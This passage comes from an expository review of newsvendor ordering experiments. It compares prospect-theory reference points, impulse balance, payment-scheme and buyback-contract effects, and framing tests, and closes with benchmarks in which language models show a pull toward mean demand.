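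#### Is the estimated loss aversion plausible?

Uppari and Hasija do not stress it, but their estimates of loss aversion also support using mean demand as the reference point. With that reference point, the fitted distributions have an average λ of about 2.3 in the laboratory and 2.6 online, not far above the 1.955 in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. The model with Long and Nasiry's reference point fits almost as well, but only with averages of roughly 13 and 40. No study of gambles suggests that typical people are so loss averse, so this second-best model is a weaker competitor than its prediction error implies.

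The fitted distributions for mean demand also put about a quarter of the laboratory subjects and a third of the online subjects at a λ below 1. These people should order more than the benchmark, and their share is similar to the share of subjects whom Lau, Hasija and Bearden found outside the range. In their surveys, Chapman and colleagues found even more people who accept losses readily.

Uppari and Hasija estimate the mean-demand model in a way that favors it. When λ is very low, the value of an order has two peaks, one on each side of mean demand. In the running example, a buyer with a λ of 0.2 has peaks at about 261 and 123 high-margin units. The peak at 261 is higher, so the theory predicts an order of 261. But Uppari and Hasija use whichever peak is closer to what the subject ordered, so an order of 123 counts as a success for the model even though the theory does not predict it.

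#### Sorting people by reference point

For the last two columns of the table, Uppari and Hasija fitted all five versions to each subject separately. Because 20 or 100 orders per subject are few for this purpose, they resampled each subject's orders 100 times to create artificial copies with similar behaviour. They then fitted each version to most of the copies, tested it on the rest and assigned the subject to the version with the highest likelihood.

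With five candidate models, 50% and 56% are well above the 20% that random assignment would give. But resampling adds no information about a person, and each subject in these data faced only one margin. A subject who orders 60 high-margin units when the benchmark is 75 might be comparing with mean demand or might hate losing money. Orders from the same person for a low-margin product would distinguish these explanations.

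Uppari and Hasija also considered whether the mean-demand version fits best only because λ is fitted separately for each version. They compared all five versions at the same parameter values, over a grid in which λ runs from 0 to 50, and ranked them by how close they came to each subject's average order. The mean-demand version came closest for 79% of the laboratory subjects and 84% of the online ones. However, the test mostly shows that people order closer to the middle of the range than to its ends, because almost three-quarters of the λ values in the grid are above 13. At those values, the mean-demand version predicts an order of exactly mean demand whatever the weight on profit, while greater loss aversion moves the orders predicted by the other versions towards one end of the range.

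### Very cheap and very expensive products

Some predictions can be checked without statistics. If a unit costs nothing, the buyer should order the maximum demand, because leftover units lose no money. If a unit costs as much as it sells for, the buyer should order the minimum demand. With linear value and a λ of 1, the model has no psychological effects left, so the buyer should order the benchmark quantity.

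Uppari and Hasija show that mean demand, maximum demand and the guaranteed profit pass all three tests as reference points, while Long and Nasiry's reference point fails all three. With β at 0.5, η at 1 and λ at 2.25, the buyer in Long and Nasiry's model orders about 195 units when units are free, although demand may reach 300, and about 65 when units both cost and sell for 12. With λ at 1, which removes loss aversion, the buyer orders about 188 high-margin units instead of the 225 that would maximize expected profit.

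Using the average profit of the same order as the reference point passes two tests but can fail when units are free. If η is 0.5 and λ is 2.25, the buyer orders about 166 free units, because a larger order would raise the profit the buyer expects and so increase the disappointment when demand is low.

Both failures occur because, in both models, the reference point moves with the order and the unit cost cancels out of gains and losses. Cost therefore affects the order only through the separate concern for expected profit. If that concern has little weight, the order hardly changes even when the product is free or worthless.

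A supplier who relied on such a model would set the wrong price. Uppari and Hasija simulate a supplier who has no costs and sells to the laboratory subjects, with demand between 0 and 100. A supplier who knew how each subject orders would charge 65% of the retail price and earn 996. One who used Long and Nasiry's model would charge 81%, expecting retailers to keep buying at high prices, and earn 742. One who used the mean-demand model would charge 62% and earn 986. This comparison favours the mean-demand model somewhat, because the simulated retailers follow the versions fitted to the subjects, and half of them follow the mean-demand version. Even so, it shows that two models with similar prediction errors can lead a supplier to set very different prices.

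#### An experiment with eleven unit costs

Ockenfels and Selten tested the whole range of unit costs, from 0 to 10, for a product that sold for 10. They recruited 340 people at the University of Cologne and gave each person one cost. Demand was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and everyone ordered for 200 rounds.

They wanted to test a theory of their own, impulse balance. After each round, a buyer who ordered too little feels an impulse to order more, and one who ordered too much feels an impulse to order less. The strength of the impulse is the profit missed, and actual losses of money count twice. The buyer settles where upward and downward impulses are equal on average. For uniform demand from zero to a maximum of D and worthless leftovers, this happens when

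(p − c) · (D − q)² = c · (1 + c/p) · q²

The left-hand side comes from missed sales and the right-hand side from leftovers. The c/p in the bracket is the extra weight on losses. Ockenfels and Selten fixed this weight in advance, so the formula has no parameter to fit.

The next table compares their averages with three predictions. The column for mean demand assumes linear value, no separate concern for expected profit, and the distribution of λ that Uppari and Hasija fitted to measurements from a 2007 study of gambles by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv. In that distribution, λ averages about 2.2 and is below 1 for about a fifth of people. The random-error column uses Su's model with the amount of error that best fits these data.

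| Unit cost | Benchmark | Average order | Mean demand as reference | Impulse balance | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 1 | 90 | 72.7 | 84 | 74 | 81 |
| 2 | 80 | 64.5 | 69 | 65 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 60.3 | 59 | 57 | 68 |
| 4 | 60 | 56.3 | 54 | 51 | 59 |
| 5 | 50 | 50.6 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 6 | 40 | 36.9 | 46 | 39 | 41 |
| 7 | 30 | 33.2 | 41 | 33 | 32 |
| 8 | 20 | 29.5 | 31 | 27 | 25 |
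| 9 | 10 | 18.4 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

People ordered almost the maximum when units were free and almost none when there was no margin. Random errors can't produce this, because an error at either end of the range can only move the order toward the middle.

Anchoring with a fixed fraction, psychological costs of leftovers and shortages, and overconfidence fit just as badly. With uniform demand, each makes the order fall in a straight line as the unit cost rises. The parameter values that match the average high-margin order in the first experiment imply an order of only 66 to 68 out of 100 when units are free. Ockenfels and Selten's statistical test strongly rejects a straight line of any slope.

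Uppari and Hasija used the same data to check the shape of the predicted curve. The average order stays near the benchmark at both extremes of cost and bends towards mean demand in between. Of their five reference points, only mean demand produces this shape with every distribution of λ they tried. The curve bends because the pull towards mean demand depends on the unit cost. If a unit sells for 10, only extremely loss-averse buyers order mean demand when it costs 1, but every buyer with a λ above 1.5 does when it costs 4.

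The mean-demand model fits less well in detail. Its predicted average order typically differs from the actual average by about 5 units, compared with 9 for the benchmark, 7 for random errors and 3 for impulse balance. The model's gap is largest at unit costs of 1, 6 and 7. At a cost of 6, the average order was below the benchmark and farther from mean demand, which contradicts the pull-to-centre pattern. Uppari and Hasija treat this point as an anomaly and leave it out of their curve. Impulse balance predicts an order slightly below the benchmark at that cost, but the actual average was even lower.

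Impulse balance also does well in the experiments from 2000. For the original demand range, it predicts orders of 182 and 91 units, and the students ordered 177 and 134. For the higher range, it predicts about 1,090 and 1,010, and they ordered 1,093 and 1,022. The prediction of 91 is a serious error, but the other three are close for a formula without free parameters.

Two things limit what one can conclude from its success in Cologne. After every round, the participants saw what they would have earned by ordering exactly the quantity demanded, which is the comparison the theory assumes people make. The formula also gives a single order for everyone, while participants' orders differed considerably at the same unit cost. Ockenfels and Selten acknowledge that it does not predict how much people differ. The mean-demand model fits the averages less closely but offers a reason for the differences.

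### Reference point or anchor?

If buyers' reference order is mean demand, their orders should cluster at exactly that quantity. Uppari and Hasija checked for this cluster in histograms from five sets of experiments, each with a high and a low margin. Mean demand was the most common order in nine of the ten cases and the second most common in the other. Of their five versions of the model, only the one based on mean demand predicts the cluster at both margins.

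Anchoring also predicts orders exactly equal to mean demand, since some people may never move from their starting point. A preference for round numbers predicts them too, because mean demand in these experiments was 50, 100 or 1,000. A mean of 137 would have helped separate this preference from the other explanations.

Uppari and Hasija also found that buyers fall less short of the best possible profit when the benchmark equals mean demand than when it is well above or below. This rules out some of the other reference points, but buyers drawn to the middle for any reason would show the same pattern.

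Their main statistical comparison included only prospect theory models, so it shows that mean demand fits best of the five reference points, but not that loss aversion keeps orders near it. The estimates also assume linear value and no probability weighting. Diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting both shift the predicted orders, so a model that included them might produce quite different values of λ for individual buyers, though mean demand would probably still fit best.

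If mean demand is a reference point, people who reject gambles with possible losses should order close to 150, and people who readily accept them should order past the benchmark. If it is only an anchor, their attitude to losses should not affect their orders. Uppari and Hasija infer loss aversion (λ) from the orders or take its distribution from other people, so we cannot use their data to tell which explanation is right. That would require measuring both loss aversion and orders in the same individuals.

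The effect of experience weakly favours the anchor. At all eleven unit costs in Cologne, the average order was closer to the benchmark in the second 100 rounds than in the first. With a unit cost of 1, it rose from 68 to 77. Experience had a much larger effect in the near-continuous task in *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*. People who adjust too little from the anchor because they do not know how far to go should improve with practice, but there is no obvious reason for a dislike of losses to fade. Practice might instead change the reference point, if people begin to compare each order with their own recent orders rather than with mean demand.

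## Changing the frame, the payment and the decision maker, 2013 to 2026

Experimenters cannot observe a buyer's reference point directly, but they can try to move it. They usually keep the profit from every combination of order and demand the same, and change only how the task describes that profit or when the money changes hands. A profit maximiser orders the same quantity regardless, but a buyer who judges results as gains or losses may not, because the same result can look like a gain in one description and a loss in another.

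### Paying before or after demand is known

Chen, Kök and Tong (2013), in *The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions*, compared three ways of paying for the same stock.

| Scheme | When ordering, per unit | After demand, per unit sold | After demand, per unit left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own financing | Pay c | Receive p | Nothing |
| Supplier financing | Nothing | Receive p − c | Pay c |
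| Customer financing | Receive p − c | Nothing | Pay p |

At a price of 2 and a unit cost of 1, a buyer who orders 10 units and sells 7 earns 4 under every scheme.

In the first study, 99 students at Duke University each ordered for 25 rounds under one scheme, at that price and cost. They rolled three dice to determine demand, which averaged 10.5. They put poker chips in a square representing the store and exchanged play money with an assistant at each stage. The critical fractile was one half, so orders of 10 and 11 both maximised expected profit. These orders were also at the centre of the demand range, so the pull-to-centre pattern could not distort the comparison.

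The table gives the average orders in this study and the two that followed.

| Study | Benchmark | Own financing | Supplier financing | Customer financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 10 or 11 | 11.73 | 10.57 | 9.75 |
| Second study, all money paid after demand | 10 or 11 | 11.65 | 10.67 | 9.67 |
| Third study, high margin (price 4, cost 1) | 13 | 11.82 | 11.23 | 9.90 |
| Third study, low margin (price 4, cost 3) | 8 | 10.48 | 9.31 | 9.14 |

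Loss aversion does not predict this ranking. A buyer who looks only at final profit would order the same quantity under every scheme, whether the reference point is zero or the profit from ordering mean demand. Chen and colleagues therefore considered a buyer who treats the first payment as settled and then starts counting again from zero. The fractile becomes (p − λc)/p with own financing and (p − c)/(λp) with customer financing, and both are below the benchmark fractile when λ exceeds 1. In the first study, a buyer with a λ of 2.25 would order about 10 units with supplier financing, 8 with customer financing and none with own financing, because a unit that feels as if it costs 2.25 can bring in only 2. The students, however, placed their largest orders with own financing.

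Impatience does not explain the observed orders either, because a buyer who discounts later payments should order least with own financing, where the cost comes first, and most with customer financing.

Chen and colleagues explain the orders with prospective accounting, which Prelec and Loewenstein proposed for consumers in 1998. People count future payments in full but largely write off past ones, which is why a prepaid holiday can feel almost free. If θ is the weight on money that changes hands when the buyer orders, the fractile is (p − θc)/p with own financing and θ(p − c)/p with customer financing. The first study gives a θ of about 0.71 for costs and 0.81 for income. To fit the same orders, the loss-aversion formulas would need a λ of about 0.7 in one scheme and 1.2 in the other.

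The second study, with 57 new students, moved all payments to the end of the round but still fixed the first amount at the time of the order. The ranking stayed the same. While waiting for the dice, several students set the money aside or held it before anyone had asked them to pay.

The values of θ from the first study predict how much orders should differ between payment schemes in the third. Orders under own financing should exceed those under supplier financing by 0.73 units at the high margin and 1.74 at the low margin, and the actual differences were 0.59 and 1.17. Orders under supplier financing should exceed those under customer financing by 1.17 units at the high margin and 0.46 at the low margin, and the actual differences were 1.33 and 0.17. The differences of 0.59 and 0.17 were not statistically significant, but the model correctly predicted that these two would be the smallest.

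This result may also help explain why the pull towards mean demand is often stronger at low margins. Most ordering experiments, including Schweitzer and Cachon's, resemble own financing. A buyer in the running example with a θ of 0.71 orders about 247 high-margin units and 140 low-margin ones. The low-margin order is close to the students' 134, but the high-margin order is far above their 177, so underweighting the cost can't replace the other explanations. Added to an equal pull at both margins, however, it would move low-margin orders further from the profit-maximizing quantity and high-margin orders closer to it. In the third study, the pull was indeed stronger at the low margin with own financing, about equal with supplier financing and stronger at the high margin with customer financing.

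The evidence that students write off past payments is weaker than the evidence that the payment schemes matter. After the dice roll, a student with own financing receives 2 for each unit sold, a student with customer financing pays 2 for each unit left over, and a student with supplier financing receives or pays only 1 per unit. Someone who simply reacted to the largest amount would produce the same ranking. The second study changed the timing of the payments but kept these amounts.

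*Replication Report for "The Effect of Payment Schemes on Inventory Decisions"* (Leider and Keppler, 2023) preregistered the prediction that orders are larger with own financing than with customer financing. The original difference was 1.98 units. Online replications found differences of 1.42 at the University of Texas at Dallas and 0.90 at the University of Michigan, where the result was not statistically significant. Following the project's rule, the Michigan team then repeated the study in person and found a significant difference of 1.13. Repeating a study after it fails makes a success by chance more likely, but orders were larger with own financing in all three replications. The true effect is probably little more than half the original one.

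### Refunds for unsold stock

*Designing Buyback Contracts for Irrational But Predictable Newsvendors* (Becker-Peth, Katok and Thonemann, 2013) varies the buyer's terms of supply. The researchers offered 53 students two contracts for a product that sold for 100, with demand between 1 and 100. Under the first contract, a unit cost 50 and the supplier took nothing back. Under the second, a unit cost 80 and the supplier refunded 60 for each unsold unit. The refund serves as the salvage value s, so both contracts have a critical fractile of one half and a benchmark order of 50 units. The students ordered an average of 41.2 units under the first contract and 59.4 under the second.

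Standard prospect theory has trouble explaining this gap. For any order and demand, profit under the second contract is exactly 40% of profit under the first. With the usual power value function, the best order stays the same when every gain and loss shrinks by the same factor, whether the buyer measures them from zero profit or from the profit that mean demand would have earned. A risk-averse buyer would order more when the stakes are smaller, but never more than 50.

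Becker-Peth and colleagues suggest that buyers keep separate mental accounts for sales and leftovers. They asked 46 students to compare two newspaper sellers who both made 200 euros, one entirely from sales and one partly from refunds. Thirty-three thought the seller with the refunds would be happier, six chose the other and seven saw no difference. In their model the order is

q = (1 − ω) · F⁻¹[(p − c)/(p − c + λ(c − ρs))] + ω · μ

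where F⁻¹ turns a fractile into a quantity, μ is mean demand, ω is the strength of the pull towards it and ρ is the weight on refunds. Here λ multiplies the cost of every unsold unit, even on days that end in profit. It is therefore a different quantity from the λ that applies only when the whole day makes a loss.

They estimated the model from the orders of 31 students under 28 contracts, and found a λ of 1.99, an ω of 0.28 and a ρ of 1.04. The λ is close to the average from gambles, but the model fits the orders unevenly. In four contracts with a benchmark of 50, average orders rose from 33 to 37, 48 and 57 as the refund rose from 0 to 30, 60 and 90. The fitted model gives about 38, 39, 40 and 57, so it misses most of the rise between the first and third contracts.

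The low-margin orders are also unusual. With no refund, the students ordered 23 units at a unit cost of 65, when the benchmark was 35, and 18 units at a cost of 80, when the benchmark was 20. These orders are below the benchmark, as loss aversion measured from zero profit predicts, rather than between the benchmark and mean demand. The students saw many contracts in one sitting and learned nothing about demand until the end. Perhaps the tendency to order closer to mean demand at low margins depends partly on placing the same order repeatedly and watching demand, though Schweitzer and Cachon's students showed it in their first round.

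Unlike most models of ordering, this one has passed a test on orders that weren't used to fit it. Becker-Peth and colleagues estimated parameters for each of 19 new students, then designed contracts to steer each student to a target quantity. Average orders differed from the predictions by only 1.2 units, and the joint expected profit of supplier and buyer was 12.3% higher than under contracts designed for profit maximisers. These results show that orders respond predictably to contract terms, but they don't establish that λ measures a dislike of losses. In another group, the estimate of λ fell from 3.46 to 2.06 after students had learned how to calculate the benchmark. If that drop is real, the higher estimate partly reflected confusion rather than loss aversion.

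### Earning a profit or avoiding a shortfall

A more direct test keeps the payments the same and changes only the stated goal. The buyer tries either to maximize profit or to minimize the gap between that profit and what they would have earned if they had known demand in advance. Prospect theory predicts that this wording matters because people tend to avoid risk when they face gains but seek it when they face losses, a switch researchers call risk reversal.

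Buyers order too little of high-margin products, possibly because they dislike risk. In *The Use of Framing in Inventory Decisions*, Schultz, Robinson and colleagues (2018) hoped that a loss frame might reverse this dislike and persuade buyers to order more. They found risk reversal in the one treatment with a single question, but not in their exploratory experiment or the other four treatments, which each had several questions.

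The prediction is less clear than it sounds. The table applies it to the running example for a buyer with linear value, true probabilities and a λ of 2.25.

| What the buyer compares profit with | High-margin order | Low-margin order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 209 | 44 |
| The average profit with perfect knowledge (1,350 or 450) | 176 | 75 |
| The profit that perfect knowledge would have earned that day | 225 | 75 |

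A buyer who reads the shortfall as a gap from a fixed target cuts the high-margin order, from 209 to 176. A buyer who compares results day by day raises it to the benchmark. Diminishing sensitivity does not push the second buyer any further. Every result is now a loss, at a rate of p − c for each missing unit and c for each leftover one. With demand uniform between 0 and 300, the best order for any exponent satisfies

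(p − c) · (300 − q) = c · q

and the solution is the benchmark. So "people gamble when they face losses" does not translate into "people order more". Too small an order is also a gamble.

The negative result therefore rules out the practical claim that rewording the goal reliably changes how much people order over a series of decisions, but it is weak evidence against prospect theory. Buyers may have translated the shortfall back into profit once they had seen a few results. If they compare every order with mean demand, as the best-fitting version of the theory assumes, a new description of the goal need not change the comparison. Schultz and colleagues also warn that averages can hide differences between people, so opposite reactions may have cancelled out. Tokar, Aloysius and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exploring Framing Effects in Inventory Control Decisions* that there is more than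 one type of framing effect. The failure of one frame is therefore weak evidence about others.

In *The newsvendor problem*, Surti, Celani and Gajpal argue that the relative costs of leftovers and lost sales put buyers in a gain or a loss frame. They inferred the frame from these costs and did not manipulate it separately. Because changing the costs also changes the benchmark and the risk, their design does not isolate the effect of framing.

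### Does feedback remove the effect?

In *The newsvendor problem*, two forms of feedback improved neither the orders nor the apparent sensitivity to gains and losses. Feedback should have helped if a reference point distorted orders only because buyers misjudged the consequences. Subjects took more risk over time instead of moving towards the benchmark. The payment effect also persisted. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the differences between payment schemes were clearer over all 25 rounds than in the first round.

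The near-continuous ordering task of Brokesova, Deck and Peliova produced the opposite result. In Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, Deck attributes the improvement to rapid, repeated feedback. The amount of experience probably explains some of the disagreement. The starting points also differed, because Surti, Celani and Gajpal's subjects began on the opposite side of the benchmark from mean demand and so did not have the usual pull toward mean demand to unlearn.

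### How far each change moved orders

Dividing each change in the average order by the standard deviation of demand puts the experiments on one scale.

| Change | Shift in average order | Did a prediction made beforehand get the direction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Own instead of customer financing, original study | 0.67 | Loss aversion did not predict it |
| The same change, three replications | 0.30 to 0.48 | Yes, registered in advance |
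| Unit cost 80 with a refund of 60, instead of 50 with none | 0.63 | No, the stated hypothesis was no difference |
| Shortfall instead of profit, several questions | None found | No, risk reversal did not appear |
| Unit cost 3 instead of 9, Schweitzer and Cachon | 0.49 | Yes, but much smaller than the benchmark's shift of 1.73 |

How a buyer finances an order can affect its size as much as the unit cost does. In the third study by Chen and colleagues, tripling the unit cost under own financing lowered the average order by 1.34 units. At the high margin, switching from own to customer financing lowered it by 1.92 units, even though every possible profit stayed the same.

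The two changes that worked altered the per-unit amounts buyers see when they consider ordering one more unit. Rewording the overall goal left buyers to work out those amounts themselves. These results fit buyers who react to the numbers in front of them better than buyers who hold a stable reference point for total profit.

### Language models as buyers

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Each model ordered for 20 rounds under each of two frames. One prompt emphasised profit, and the other asked the model to minimise the shortfall from the expected profit under perfect information.

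Zhao and colleagues measured the pull towards mean demand, which is 0% for an order at the benchmark and 100% for one at the mean. At a unit cost of 3, GPT-4o's pull was 100% in one frame and 92.5% in the other, so it ordered at or close to mean demand in both. The pull was about 41% for GPT-4.1 and about 138% for DeepSeek-V3, which ordered less than mean demand when it should have ordered more. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no pull. The models reacted less than people do to the previous round's demand.

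None of the models showed risk reversal. Qwen's pull was 70% in the profit frame and 74% in the shortfall frame. In the running example, it would order 172.5 units in the profit frame and 169.5 in the shortfall frame, which is the opposite of what would be expected if a loss frame led to larger orders. Prompting Qwen to reason more slowly and deliberately had a far greater effect than changing the frame, reducing its pull to about 25% in both frames.

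These scores describe the models of that time. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found the pull toward the mean in three models, whose orders clustered around the mean of 150 when demand followed a uniform or a normal distribution. At low margins the models often ordered more than the mean when the best order was below it. *LLM Biases* (2026), a review, cites work from 2025 in which leading models kept deviating from the best order even when the prompt included the formula for it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested newer models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, on orders over many periods. Across 1,320 problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on its own and 0.538 when it could accept or override the recommendation of a standard ordering algorithm. That study did not vary the frame, so it does not show whether newer models respond to framing.

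Qwen's pull of 70% is close to the students' 64% in Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment, but the same order can have different causes. A student may stay near 150 because earning less than an order of 150 would have earned would feel like a loss. A model has no money at stake, but it may produce a number near 150 because the prompt gives the range of demand, or because its training text included papers that report what people ordered in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models match statistical patterns in text instead of reasoning towards an answer, though the orders alone cannot confirm this. Also, 20 rounds from one model are not equivalent to data from 20 people, because differences between people have been among the best evidence for distinguishing the theories.

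Changing the task would reveal more than repeating it. Researchers could give a model the three payment schemes with an unfamiliar range of demand and see whether it orders most under own financing, less under supplier financing and least under customer financing, as the students did. They could also replace the orders with lettered lotteries that have the same payoffs, a change that altered people's choices in the experiment by Kremer, Minner and Van Wassenhove. If the model's pull toward average demand disappeared when the prompt no longer gave a range of demand, its orders would depend on the numbers in the prompt and not on weighing gains against losses.
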